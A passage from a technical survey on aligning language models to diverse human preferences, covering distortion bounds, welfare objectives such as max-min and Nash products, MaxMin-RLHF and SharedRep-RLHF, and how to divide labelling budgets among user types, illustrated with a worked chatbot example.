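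This is consistent with the dilution argument. The theorem of Zhang and colleagues concerns exact win rates and does not bound the number of comparisons needed to estimate them. It also requires comparisons among five responses to the same prompt, whereas the basic RLHF procedure shows people two. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) reports an argument by Chidambaram and colleagues that, when groups are unrecorded, developers should collect three-way or other richer feedback instead of relying on binary labels.

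Anonymous data also don't show which tastes occur together in the same person. *Learning Mixed Multinomial Logit Model from Ordinal Data* (Oh and Shah, 2014) describes two populations, each made up of two equally common types with fixed rankings.

| Population | Ranking of one half | Ranking of the other half |
|---|---|---|
| First | a, b, c, d | b, a, d, c |
| Second | b, a, c, d | a, b, d, c |

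In both populations, half the people prefer a to b and half prefer c to d. The same people hold both preferences in the first population, but different people hold them in the second. We cannot distinguish the populations even from comparisons of three items at a time. If a and b were short and long answers, and c and d were answers with and without references, a system could learn how popular each feature was but not whether people who like short answers also want references, which is the kind of link that personalisation depends on.

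Several comparisons from each person can reveal the different types of user. Oh and Shah give an algorithm that learns $M$ types over $n$ items, provided the types are sufficiently different and $M$ is far below $n^{2/7}$. Five types therefore need many more than 280 items. Unlike the clustering methods for returning users, the algorithm needs only a few comparisons per person, but it needs a very large number of people, on the order of $M^{3.5}n^3(\log n)^4$.

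### How much welfare can the missing information cost?

Gölz and colleagues measure the damage by distortion, the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average reward and the average reward of the policy learned from unlimited data. They scale rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and assume that a user prefers a response with reward $u$ to one with reward $u'$ with probability $\sigma\big(k(u-u')\big)$. (They write $\beta$ for $k$, but we already use $\beta$ for the weight of the KL penalty.) Here $k$ is the range of rewards on the Bradley-Terry scale, so the chatbot's rewards from 0 to 4 correspond to $k=4$.

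If each user provides one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\kappa=\frac k2\cdot\frac{1+e^{-k}}{1-e^{-k}}.$$

The proof hides one good response among many poor ones. A small share $w$ of users give response $a$ a reward of 1 and everything else 0. The others give $a$ nothing and every other response a tiny reward $\varepsilon$. Every contest is a coin flip if

$$w\big(\sigma(k)-\tfrac12\big)=(1-w)\,\frac{k\varepsilon}{4},$$

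where the right side uses the slope of the logistic function at zero. The average reward of $a$ is $w$, and that of any other response is $(1-w)\varepsilon$. Their ratio is $\kappa$. With all win rates at one half, no method can find $a$ except by guessing, and guessing rarely works when there are many responses.

Nash learning from human feedback achieves this bound. It looks for a policy that wins at least half its comparisons, on average, against every permitted rival, including the policy with the highest average reward. Gölz and colleagues bound the logistic curve by a linear expression in the two rewards, so a win rate of at least one half against that policy guarantees that the learned policy earns at least $1/\kappa$ of the highest average reward.

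Standard RLHF without a KL penalty chooses the Borda winner. Gölz and colleagues bounded its distortion by $\kappa^2$. In *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, Alipour and Goyal (2026) prove a bound of $2\kappa$ for any number of responses, provided all responses count equally. For large $k$ this is nearly the best possible.

| Range of rewards $k$ | Unavoidable distortion, $\kappa$ | RLHF: bound of Gölz and colleagues, $\kappa^2$ | RLHF: bound of Alipour and Goyal, $2\kappa$ |
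|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 | 2.16 |
| 2 | 1.31 | 1.72 | 2.63 |
| 4 | 2.07 | 4.30 | 4.15 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 25.0 | 10.0 |

The author calculates that the newer bound is better only when $k$ exceeds about 3.8. Alipour and Goyal also show that counting only people's first choices is much worse, because its distortion can grow exponentially in $k$ if there are enough options. Pairwise comparisons therefore retain useful information about welfare, even after Borda counting.

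Limiting how far the policy may move from the starting model can make RLHF much less reliable. Gölz and colleagues construct a case in which nearly all comparisons involve a popular response that the starting model almost never gives. The policy can't move far enough to give that response often, so it must choose between two others. The fitted reward ranks these two by how often each beats the popular one, and gets their order wrong. The distortion grows exponentially in $k$, while Nash learning keeps its bound of $\kappa$. The example requires the comparisons to come from a very different distribution than the starting model's responses, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the two distributions match.

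A weakness of distortion is that it depends on where each user's zero lies. For the chatbot, choosing the short answer instead of the long one gives a ratio of $1.6/1.2\approx1.33$. Adding 4 points to every reward changes nobody's choices and leaves the loss at 0.4 points, but lowers the ratio to 1.08. The suboptimality used in earlier sections does not have this problem.

Gölz and colleagues show that, even with more comparisons per person, the bound still applies to any method that gives little probability to a response that loses every head-to-head contest. Borda counting and Nash learning both have this property, which most people would call sensible. But when the chatbot has only two answers, the long one loses its only contest and still has the higher average reward. A method that uses repeated labels to maximise average reward must therefore sometimes choose a response that most people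 vote against.

Knowing which groups each user belongs to can also help. Brodkey and colleagues give an algorithm that achieves a distortion of $\kappa$ in every named group at once, even when groups overlap, from one comparison per user. The number of users it needs grows only logarithmically with the number of groups, but in inverse proportion to the smallest group's share of the population. In an experiment with people's ratings of four coffees, the average distortion in the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. The gain depends on how well group membership predicts taste. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite and the policy is free to give it, the group's distortion approaches 1. If membership is unrelated to taste, $\kappa$ remains the best possible guarantee.

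## One policy for everyone: choosing an objective and paying for it

Once developers have fitted a reward function to every type, they know what each type wants. A single policy for everyone still needs a single objective. In their theory of multi-party RLHF, Zhong and colleagues study three welfare functions. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$, these are the sum of rewards, the minimum gain and the Nash product of gains:

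$$\sum_m r_m(x,y),\qquad \min_m\big[r_m(x,y)-r_m^0(x)\big],\qquad \prod_m\big[r_m(x,y)-r_m^0(x)\big].$$

The baseline $r_m^0(x)$ is the reward of the response that type $m$ likes least, and every type counts equally whatever its size.

The three can disagree even in a tiny example. Give the chatbot two more answers: a long one that opens with a summary, and a short one with a link to details. (The chatbot examples and their arithmetic are again the author's.)

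| Answer | Brief users | Thorough users | Sum | Minimum | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 0 | 4 | **4** | 0 | 0 |
| Long with summary | 1 | 2.6 | 3.6 | 1 | **2.6** |
| Short with link | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | **1.5** | 2.25 |
| Short | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Each type's least favourite answer has reward 0, so the baselines change nothing yet. The minimum depends only on the worst-served type. As *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) explains, the Nash product falls towards zero if anyone gains almost nothing, but still rises when others gain. If we weighted the types by their shares of 60% and 40%, the long answer with a summary would win on the sum, by 1.64 to 1.60.

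The sum, the product and the minimum all belong to one family of objectives, with a parameter $a$. For positive gains $u_m$, the quantity to maximise is $\sum_m u_m^a$ when $0<a\le1$, the product when $a=0$, and $-\sum_m u_m^a$ when $a<0$. The sum is the case $a=1$, and the minimum is the limit as $a$ goes to minus infinity. *When to Ask a Question* (2026), a study of when an AI tool should question its user before responding, treats the parameter of this family as a measure of aversion to inequality. In the table, the long answer scores highest when $a$ is above about 0.85, the long answer with a summary when $a$ is between about −0.64 and 0.85, and the short answer with a link when $a$ is below about −0.64.

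The order of averaging and computing welfare also matters. Zhong and colleagues compute welfare for each prompt and then average over prompts, whereas Chakraborty and colleagues average each group's reward over prompts and then take the minimum. Suppose the chatbot can give only the short or the long answer, and gives the short one on half of all prompts. Brief users get an average reward of 1 and thorough users 2, so the minimum of the averages is 1. But on each prompt one of the two groups gets 0, so the average of the minimums is 0.

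### What the bounds require

Zhong and colleagues estimate all rewards jointly from $n$ comparisons per type, using the shared-feature estimator described earlier, and then choose a policy pessimistically. The estimator bounds each type's error by $\rho$, which is of order $r/\sqrt n$ when there are many types.

For all three objectives they prove

$$\mathrm{SubOpt}(\hat\pi)\ \lesssim\ M\,\rho\,\Lambda,$$

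where $\Lambda$ is a coverage coefficient. They extend the Nash bound to tasks with several steps, provided that the learner knows the dynamics.

The objectives differ in what $\Lambda$ must cover. For the sum, the data need to cover only the best policy's responses. The minimum and the Nash product depend on each type's gain in reward over its least favourite response, so the data must also cover that response, which developers have little reason to show anybody.

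For example, suppose we add a rambling answer worth 1 to thorough users and somewhere between −2 and 0 to brief ones. The sum never selects it, so its exact reward doesn't affect that objective's choice, but it can affect the choices of the other two. If brief users give it 0, the choices in the table stay the same. If they give it −2, their gain from every other answer rises by 2, so the minimum selects the long answer with a summary and the Nash product selects the plain long answer.

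Zhong and colleagues mention the reward under a reference policy as another possible baseline. The data usually cover that policy well, but it may be hard to improve on it for everyone at once. If the reference policy picks one of the four answers in the table at random, brief users average a reward of 1.125 and thorough users 2.025. No single answer exceeds both averages, so a Nash solution would have to randomise.

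For the Nash product they also prove approximate Pareto efficiency. At any prompt, no other response gives every type at least the same gain and one type more than $1+\tau$ times its gain. If $P$ is the best achievable product and $\xi$ is the suboptimality bound at that prompt, their proof gives

$$\tau=\frac{\xi}{P-\xi}.$$

With $P=2.6$ and $\xi=0.5$, we could raise one type's gain by at most 24% without hurting another type. With $P=0.6$ the limit is 500%, so the guarantee is weak when types have little to gain in common.

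### Does the loss grow with the number of types?

For the sum, the factor $M$ in these bounds comes from adding the losses of $M$ types. Dividing by $M$ leaves an average loss of order $\rho\Lambda$, so this factor does not imply that the average loss is 20 times as large with 20 types as with one.

The sum may be cheaper still, because a large error for one type does little harm when the average error is small. We can therefore use the joint estimator's bound on the average squared error directly. By the author's derivation, the average loss is then of order

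$$\Lambda\sqrt{\frac rn+\frac{rd\log d}{Mn}},$$

and the proof no longer has to assume that users are diverse. With 500 types, 100 given features, five shared ones and 1,000 comparisons per type, the square root is about 0.10, compared with 0.22 for $\rho$.

The minimum does not need the factor either. If we change several numbers by at most $e$ each, their minimum changes by at most $e$. Zhong and colleagues prove a lemma to this effect, but in the next line they replace the largest error with the sum of all the errors, which is where $M$ enters. Keeping the largest error gives

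$$\mathrm{SubOpt}(\hat\pi)\ \lesssim\ \rho\;\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_m\Lambda_m(x)\Big],$$

where $\Lambda_m(x)$ measures how well type $m$'s data cover the relevant responses to prompt $x$.

This version also corrects the coverage coefficient. The published proof bounds the average size of the errors by the size of their average, but the average size can be larger. For example, errors of +1 on one prompt and −1 on another average to zero, yet they can change the minimum on both. The proof for the Nash product uses the same step, so both objectives need coverage prompt by prompt.

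The Nash bound has a more serious problem of scale, because its hidden constant is $(2R)^{M-1}$ when rewards lie between $-R$ and $R$. An error in one gain is multiplied by all the others, so at $R=1$ with 20 types the constant is 524,288. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) instead reports Nash welfare as a geometric mean, the $M$-th root of the product. Taking the root doesn't change which response to a prompt is best, and it puts the result back in the units of reward. If every type gains at least $g$ under the best policy, and pessimism undervalues each gain by at most $e<g$, the geometric mean falls by at most a fraction $e/g$. The number of types no longer appears in this bound, but the bound is poor if any type gains very little.

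Zhong and colleagues do prove a lower bound of order $\Lambda M\sqrt{r/n}$ for the Nash product, which seems to make the factor unavoidable. Their construction takes $M$ identical users, each facing the hard problem of Zhu and colleagues. If the learned policy falls short by $\Delta$ for each user and the best reward is $R^\star$, the product loses

$$(R^\star)^M-(R^\star-\Delta)^M\approx M(R^\star)^{M-1}\Delta.$$

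With identical users, the geometric mean loses only $\Delta$, so the $M$ again comes from the scale of the product. In the hard problem, $R^\star$ is only about $1/r$, so $(R^\star)^{M-1}$, which the proof treats as a constant, shrinks exponentially as types are added.

The proof seems to have another gap. Identical users supply $Mn$ comparisons about one reward function, and a learner can pool them. The single-user lower bound then applies with $Mn$ in place of $n$, which supports a factor of $\sqrt M$ rather than $M$. Because these users agree about everything, the construction also can't show how much worse a learner does when users disagree. The amount of data required does grow with the number of types, since developers need $n$ comparisons from each.

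### Which objectives can comparisons support?

Shirali and colleagues object to the minimum and the Nash product on different grounds. Comparisons determine each type's rewards only up to a constant, so a well-defined rule for combining them should give the same result whatever those constants are. They prove (Proposition 3.1) that, under weak regularity conditions, the only rules that do this and score a response by combining the types' rewards for it are weighted sums (plus a constant).

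The proof requires the difference between two responses' scores to stay the same when we add a constant to any type's rewards. The score must then be additive in the rewards, and an additive function that is continuous or monotone is linear. The proposition as printed assumes only that the ranking stays the same, which is slightly too weak, because the cube of the sum ranks responses exactly as the sum does but is not a weighted sum. The result holds if we instead assume that the KL-penalised policy stays the same, since that policy depends on differences in score.

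Subtracting a baseline removes the constant. If we add 2 to all of a type's rewards, its baseline also rises by 2 and its gains stay the same. This does not contradict the proposition, because a rule with such a baseline depends on the type's rewards for other responses. Shirali and colleagues note the same exemption for the Borda count.

We can test both sides on the chatbot.

| Change | Sum | Minimum | Nash product |
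|---|---|---|---|
| None | Long | Short with link | Long with summary |
| Add 2 to brief users' rewards, no baselines | Long | Long with summary | Long |
| Add 2 to brief users' rewards, with baselines | Long | Short with link | Long with summary |
| Halve thorough users' rewards | Long with summary | Long with summary | Long with summary |
| Add a rambling answer worth −2 to brief users | Long | Long with summary | Long |

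Without baselines, the arbitrary constant changes two of the three picks, as the proposition implies. Baselines fix this, but including the rambling answer, which nobody would choose, then has exactly the same effect as the constant did. The picks now depend on which responses count as possible. For a language model, those include every text it could write, and the worst of these is a strange basis for a bargain.

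Halving thorough users' rewards changes which policy maximises the sum, but comparisons alone cannot determine the scale of a type's rewards, as the first section explained. The case for the sum therefore depends on assuming a common scale. Only the Nash product selects the same policy after the rewards are halved.

Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, say that a linear reward model restricts rewards enough to make comparisons between groups well defined. The model does fix the additive constant in each type's reward, but only by convention. If we subtract the same vector $v$ from all feature vectors, the reward differences between responses and the fit to the data stay the same. But type $m$'s rewards all fall by $\theta_m^\top v$, which may change which type is worst off.

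Another argument for the sum doesn't depend on what comparisons reveal. Aouad and colleagues cite a 1955 theorem by Harsanyi, which assumes that individuals and society both rank lotteries by expected utility, that society treats people symmetrically, and that society is indifferent whenever every individual is. Social welfare must then be the sum of utilities. Someone who cares about fair chances can reject the assumption that society ranks lotteries by expected utility. Suppose two types each get 1 from their own favourite and 0 from the other's. The sum of expected rewards is 1 whether the policy always serves one type or tosses a fair coin, but the coin raises the minimum expected reward from 0 to 1/2.

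Shirali and colleagues concede that the choice is a social and policy question, and that a policymaker may want to give disadvantaged people more weight. A weighted sum can do this too, but someone has to justify the weights.

### Training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty and colleagues chose the minimum, after showing how far a single fitted reward can be from what a group wants. Let $\eta_u$ be group $u$'s share of the population and $\epsilon$ a measure of how distinctive its choices are. If $\phi^\star$ and $\phi_u^\star$ are the weights that reproduce the pooled choices and the group's own, then

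$$\|\phi^\star-\phi_u^\star\|\ \ge\ \frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta_u)}{4D},$$

where $D$ limits the length of the feature vectors. With two groups the reason is simple. The pooled choice probability is an average weighted by share, so its distance from group $u$'s probability is $1-\eta_u$ times the distance between the groups. Brief users pick the short answer 86 percentage points more often than thorough users do, so the pooled figure is 35 points away from brief users and 52 points away from thorough ones.

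From this they derive the lower bound on the alignment gap from the first section, which is proportional to $\epsilon(1-\eta_u)/\beta^2$. Their proof sketch bounds the gap by the square of the reward error, so $\epsilon(1-\eta_u)$ should apparently be squared too. The theorem also assumes that one reward function can reproduce the pooled choices, an assumption that usually fails with three or more responses.

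The MaxMin-RLHF method has two stages. The first starts with an initial reward function for each group, assigns each annotator to the group whose reward function best explains their choices, refits the reward functions, and repeats the assignment and refitting until the assignments stop changing. The second trains the policy in small steps, each of which finds the group with the lowest expected reward and updates the policy to increase that group's reward minus the usual KL penalty.

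Maximising the minimum still amounts to maximising a weighted sum, because the minimum of several numbers is their lowest weighted average. The procedure finds the weights, which are the least favourable ones. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024) makes this connection, but adds that one group always takes all the weight, which does not hold when groups want opposite things.

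In an example with only the short and long answers, the starting model gives each equally often and $\beta=1$. Putting all the weight on one type of user leaves the other type worse off. The solution puts about 0.78 of the weight on brief users and 0.22 on thorough ones, and gives the short answer two thirds of the time. Both types then have an expected reward of 4/3.

In the film-review experiment from the first section, with a minority of 20%, the policy trained with MaxMin-RLHF generated text that was both positive and concise. Chakraborty and colleagues also ran a larger test on Tulu2-7B, an open language model, with GPT-4 simulating the annotators. A single reward model's accuracy on the minority fell from 70% when the two groups were equal in size to 42% when the majority outnumbered the minority ten to one. The clustering sorted all users correctly after four rounds.

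Chakraborty and colleagues then measured how often each trained model beat the original one, judged by the preferences of the group that was the minority in the ten-to-one data. On three pairs of opposed preferences, MaxMin-RLHF won 56% to 60% of the time, while a model trained with a single reward learned from that data won 45% to 46%. This gap probably overstates the benefit, because MaxMin-RLHF appears to have learned from equal numbers of users in each group. Against a single reward also trained on equal numbers, it led by 2 to 8 points for the same groups. The evaluation used only 50 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

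### When the worst-off group is small

MaxMin-RLHF fits each group's reward to that group's data alone, so its estimate of the minimum can be unreliable when the worst-off group supplies few of the comparisons. Mukherjee and colleagues tested this by repeating the film-review experiment with different group sizes. The minority's scores worsened as its share of the population fell, and it needed a share of about 20% to come near parity with the majority.

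Their alternative, SharedRep-RLHF, keeps the max-min objective but estimates the rewards through shared features. Each group's weights are $\theta_u=Bw_u$, where all groups share the $K$ columns of $B$. They compared the two methods by minority users' average reward on two tasks, one using film reviews and the other school mathematics problems. In the mathematics task, the majority mostly wanted brevity and the minority mostly wanted guiding questions.

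| Minority share | Reviews: MaxMin | Reviews: SharedRep | Mathematics: MaxMin | Mathematics: SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Trained on true rewards | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

SharedRep-RLHF did better than MaxMin-RLHF for small minorities, but MaxMin-RLHF did better on mathematics once the minority reached 15%. MaxMin-RLHF also did better on mathematics with a 1% minority than with a 5% one, which suggests that the results vary a good deal between training runs.

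The theory for these gains is less convincing than the gains themselves. Mukherjee and colleagues state that each group's estimation error shrinks as the whole dataset grows, whatever the group's own size. That cannot be true in general, because it would apply even to a group that had supplied no comparisons. Other people's data can help estimate $B$, but estimating $w_u$ requires the group's own comparisons.

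Their Theorem 1 says that when the two methods produce different policies for group $u$, the MaxMin estimate loses more by at least

$$\rho_{\min}\,\xi_u-(\text{a term that shrinks as data accumulate}),$$

where $\rho_{\min}$ is the probability of the rarest prompt. The number $\xi_u$ is a gap in reward that must exist, on some prompt, under every candidate reward function. But the candidates include $B=0$, which makes all responses equally good, so $\xi_u$ is zero and the theorem establishes no advantage.

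The experiments don't test the theory either. Both had two groups, with $K=2$ for reviews and $K=16$ for mathematics. When $K$ is at least the number of groups, $B$ can hold each group's weights in its own column. The shared features then restrict nothing, so maximum likelihood gives the same linear estimates as fitting the groups separately. The author infers that the gains came from something outside the linear theory, perhaps from how gradient training behaves when both groups' data pass through a common layer.

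The sample complexity in Theorem 2 has the usual $1/\varepsilon^2$ term and a second term, of order $1/\Delta_{\min}^4$, for identifying the worst-off group. Here $\Delta_{\min}$ is the difference in entropy between that group's ideal policy and the next group's. Mukherjee and colleagues regard the second term as the extra data needed for the max-min objective. This term relies on a lemma that the worst-off group is the one whose ideal policy is the most random. Suppose brief users' rewards were 12 and 10 instead of 2 and 0. Their ideal policy would be unchanged and still more random than that of thorough users, but thorough users would be worse off under any policy.

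The second part is also unnecessary. When two groups are nearly tied, mistaking one for the other barely changes the minimum, because the minimum changes by no more than the largest error in reward.

The objection to MaxMin-RLHF still holds despite these problems, because it relies only on the ordinary one-type bound. A group with a hundredth of the comparisons has an error about ten times as large. The direct remedy is to ask that group more questions. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) separates this decision from the choice of welfare function.

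### Guarantees that need no reward

All of these objectives combine rewards that nobody observes. Another approach is to work directly with people's choices, which some developers already do by accident. Halpern and colleagues point out that many pipelines reduce the labels for each pair to a majority vote before fitting a reward. The fitted reward then ranks responses by how many majority contests they win, rather than by Borda count.

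Zhong and colleagues use a solution called the von Neumann winner, the same idea that underlies Nash learning from human feedback. For each pair of responses, define the margin

$$N(y,y')=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^M\big(2P_m(y\succ y')-1\big),$$

which is positive when $y$ wins more than half the time on average over types. A von Neumann winner is a lottery over responses whose expected margin against every rival is at least zero. One always exists, even when preferences go round in a circle.

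Their algorithm subtracts a confidence bonus from each estimated margin and finds the lottery that does best against its strongest rival. With $S$ prompts and $A$ responses, its margin against any rival is at least $-\varepsilon$, where

$$\varepsilon=8A\,\log\Big(\frac{4MSA^2}{\delta}\Big)\sqrt{\frac Cn}.$$

The coverage coefficient $C$ is hard to keep small, because the data must compare the winner's responses with every possible rival, including poor ones. The constants are also large. With one prompt, four answers, two user types, evenly sampled pairs and 95% confidence, each type must supply about a million comparisons before $\varepsilon$ falls below 1, the largest possible margin.

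With two equally weighted Bradley-Terry types, the von Neumann winner is also the response with the highest average reward, so the chatbot would give the long answer. With three types, the von Neumann winner may not have the highest average reward. In the earlier example of summaries, the medium length is the von Neumann winner because it narrowly beats each of the other two, but it has the lowest average reward.

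Zhong and colleagues also prove that the learned lottery rarely gives a response that every type considers inferior to some other. The probability of such a response falls in proportion to $n^{-1/4}$, provided each type's preferences are transitive. If everyone preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, the winning lottery would give each response a third of the time, including B, even though everyone prefers A to B.

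Winning on average also doesn't protect every type. Suppose there are $M$ types, each with a different favourite that it always chooses. Then for any lottery, at least one type's favourite beats the lottery by a margin of at least $(M-1)/M$. With ten types, that favourite wins at least 95% of the time.

Choo, Goldberg and Teh (2026), in *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, protect each stakeholder directly. Every stakeholder has a minimum standard, which may be the performance of the current system, and accepts a lottery if its expected utility reaches that standard. The algorithm proposes lotteries to stakeholders and receives only accept-or-reject answers. It must find a lottery that everyone accepts or show that none exists.

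Suppose brief users require an expected reward of 1.2 and thorough users require 2. None of the four answers meets both standards, but a chatbot that gives the long answer with a summary half the time and the short answer with a link otherwise does, providing 1.25 to brief users and 2.05 to thorough users. If we add a constant to anyone's rewards or rescale them, and adjust that person's standard to match, the same lotteries remain acceptable. The method therefore passes both tests that divided the welfare functions, without comparing one person's utility with another's.

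To learn one stakeholder's standard, the algorithm first asks whether each option is acceptable by itself. It then mixes an accepted option with a rejected one in a lottery and uses binary search to find the proportion at which the answer changes. A few of these turning points determine the whole boundary between acceptable and unacceptable lotteries.

With several stakeholders, the algorithm keeps a candidate lottery and learns a person's boundary only if that person rejects it. For $M$ stakeholders and $A$ options, this takes on the order of

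$$M^2+MA\log(1/\epsilon)$$

questions, where all utilities and standards are multiples of $\epsilon$. A randomised version learns fewer boundaries when stakeholders greatly outnumber options. With 1,000 stakeholders, four options and $\epsilon=0.01$, the formulas give about a million questions for the first version and 36,000 for the randomised one, with all constants set to 1. Choo and colleagues also prove that the number of questions must grow at least in proportion to the number of stakeholders.

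These results assume that people answer without error, whereas the Bradley-Terry model treats their choices as noisy. They also assume a short menu of options, which suits choosing between a few versions of a model better than choosing among all possible texts. Requiring unanimity also gives every stakeholder a veto. If brief users insisted on 1.5 and thorough users on 2, no lottery over the four answers would satisfy both groups, and developers would have to write a better answer or persuade someone to accept less. Choo and colleagues show that satisfying as many stakeholders as possible instead is NP-hard, even when all the utilities and standards are known.

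## Which users get the accuracy

A small average loss can include a large loss for a small group. Suppose a theorem guarantees that a personalised policy loses at most $\varepsilon$ per prompt on average, measured against each type's own best response. No type can do better than its own best response, so no type's loss is negative. A type that makes up a share $p$ of users can therefore lose up to $\varepsilon/p$ per prompt, with the maximum reached when all the error falls on that type. With $\varepsilon=0.02$, a type that makes up 1% of users could lose 2 points per prompt.

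For a common policy even this limit can fail, because a mistake that hurts one type may help another. If the chatbot gives everyone the short answer instead of the long one, the average loss is 0.4. Dividing by the 40% share of thorough users suggests that they lose at most 1 point. They actually lose 4, and the 2 points that each brief user gains conceal most of it. (The chatbot calculations in this section are the author's, as is the budget calculation below.)

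### Fewer visits, larger errors

When the system learns each type's reward separately, the regret bound for a type that arrives $T_m$ times is about $c\sqrt{T_m}$, as derived earlier. Dividing by the number of visits gives the average regret per visit:

$$\frac{\mathrm{Reg}_m(T_m)}{T_m}\ \lesssim\ \frac{c}{\sqrt{T_m}}=\frac{c}{\sqrt{p_mT}}.$$

Suppose 9,000 of 10,000 rounds come from a common type and 1,000 from a rare one. Total regret is about $95c$ for the common type and $32c$ for the rare type, but average regret per visit is $0.011c$ for the common type and $0.032c$ for the rare type. The ratio of the averages is exactly $\sqrt{9{,}000/1{,}000}=3$. The rare type's average is now where the common type's was after about 1,100 rounds, and it will not reach the common type's present average until round 90,000.

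The same thing happens offline if developers collect labels in proportion to traffic. A type with share $p$ then supplies $pn$ of the $n$ comparisons, and its error is about $\sqrt{d/(pn)}$. To bring that error down to $\eta$, developers need

$$n\approx\frac{d}{p\,\eta^2}$$

comparisons in total, so the number grows as $1/p$. A type with a 1% share needs a dataset 100 times as large as it would if everyone belonged to it. Anyone who relies on a bound for the average alone has to collect far more. Guaranteeing this type a loss of $\eta$ then requires an average loss of $p\eta$, and since the number of comparisons grows with the inverse square of the target, the dataset must be 10,000 times as large. Shared features reduce the cost for a rare type whose tastes are made up of common ones, but not for one whose tastes few others share.

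### Dividing a labelling budget

Labels need not follow traffic. Suppose developers can afford $n$ comparisons and choose how many, $n_m$, to collect from each type. To minimise the average error, they solve

$$\min_{n_1,\dots,n_M}\ \sum_m p_m\sqrt{\frac{d}{n_m}}\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad\sum_m n_m=n.$$

The average error is smallest when one more label would reduce it equally whichever type supplies the label. The reduction is proportional to $p_m n_m^{-3/2}$, so $n_m$ must be proportional to $p_m^{2/3}$. For a 90/10 population, this gives about 81% of the labels to the common type and 19% to the rare one. Minimising the largest error instead requires all errors to be equal, so every type gets the same number of labels. The next table shows the errors in units of $\sqrt{d/n}$.

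| Labels for common and rare type | Error, common type | Error, rare type | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 10% (follows traffic) | 1.05 | 3.16 | 1.26 |
| 81% and 19% (lowest average) | 1.11 | 2.31 | 1.23 |
| 50% and 50% (lowest maximum) | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

Even developers who care only about average error should ask the rare type of user nearly twice as many questions as they would if they divided questions in proportion to traffic. Compared with that proportional split, this barely changes average error but cuts the rare type's error by 27%. Asking each type the same number of questions cuts the rare type's error by 55% but raises average error by 12%.

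The exponent depends on how loss scales with error. With a KL penalty, the loss is proportional to the squared error, and the same calculation gives labels in proportion to $p_m^{1/2}$, or 75% and 25%. Coverage also affects how many labels each type needs. If the rare type's coverage coefficient is twice the common type's, equalising the losses takes four times as many labels from the rare type.

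All of this assumes that more labels from a type reduce its error at a known rate. *Representation Matters* (Rolf et al., 2021) models each group's loss as a function of its own sample size and the total, and the fitted curves followed the observed trends. But in fine-tuning experiments reported in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025), models did no better on some groups, including those defined by gender in the medical dataset MIMIC, when those groups made up a larger share of the data. Neither study concerns RLHF, but both suggest that developers should measure each type's learning curve before dividing the budget.

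### Choosing whose answers to buy

*Who Should We Listen to More?* introduces Welfare-Aware Preference Acquisition (WAPA), which makes this decision person by person. A language model first uses a profile of each person to predict their choice in every comparison. Developers can replace only some of these predictions with real answers, and WAPA selects which ones.

The method rates how well the labels represent a person by a "supervision utility" $U$. This is 1 minus the expected squared error of the labels on that person's comparisons, where a real answer counts as error-free. WAPA combines the utilities with the family of welfare functions from the previous section, in which a lower parameter $a$ means more concern for those who do badly. Nobody knows the errors in advance, so three other language models also predict the choices, and WAPA uses their average as a stand-in for the truth.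 At each step it buys the answer with the largest estimated gain in welfare, which is roughly proportional to

$$s\cdot w\cdot(U+0.5)^{a-1},$$

where $s$ is the estimated squared error of the prediction and $w$ is the person's weight. At $a=1$ the last factor disappears. At $a=-5$, a person with a utility of 0.77 counts about 26% more than one with 0.82, which is roughly the difference between the worst-served tenth and the average before anyone has answered.

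The researchers tested WAPA on four collections of role-played personas with synthetic preferences, using a query budget that covered 20% of the comparisons. They prioritised a randomly chosen tenth of the personas. Doubling this group's weight at $a=1$ raised its utility by 9 to 10 points out of 100 and gave it more than a third of the budget, but lowered both average utility and the utility of the worst-served tenth. Compared with equal weights at $a=1$, doubling the group's weight and setting $a=-5$ raised its utility by about 4 points and lowered the average by only 0.1 to 0.2 points.

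They then trained policies on the mixed labels. WAPA recovered 75% to 86% of the average improvement that real answers to every comparison would have brought, compared with 50% to 59% for BAL-PM, a method that selects comparisons by model disagreement and variety of prompts. The priorities had little effect on the trained policies, and mattered less than choosing informative comparisons. Across four settings on two of the collections, no utility measure for the personas in the training data varied by more than 0.13 points, whereas WAPA beat random selection by at least 0.37.

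The main theorem is that buying answers one at a time, always choosing the one with the largest estimated gain, maximises estimated welfare exactly. This works because each answer corrects only one label and further answers from the same person bring diminishing gains. The theorem holds the models' predictions fixed and does not guarantee their accuracy. If all four models misjudge a group in the same way, WAPA estimates little error there and buys few of that group's answers. The researchers also acknowledge that they have not shown that maximising welfare in the labels maximises it under the trained policy.

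The score $s$ also makes people who choose erratically look poorly served, even when the predictions about them are exactly right. If the first model predicts a choice with probability $u$ and the others average $v$, then $s=(u-v)^2+v(1-v)$. A comparison scores 0.25 when all the models predict 50%, but only 0.17 when the first model predicts 60% and the others predict 95%.

Another theorem in the paper shows that maximising average utility can leave a group below a standard that the budget could have met. In a version of its example, two people have utilities of 0.8 and 0.4, and there is money for one answer, which would raise the utility of whoever gives it to 1. The standards are 1 for the first person and 0.4 for the second, so only buying the first person's answer meets both. Maximising the average means buying the second person's answer. Suitable weights can correct this. Because the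 average favours the worse-off person here, the example shows that maximising it can conflict with stated priorities, not that it always neglects the worst-served.

### When the labellers are not the users

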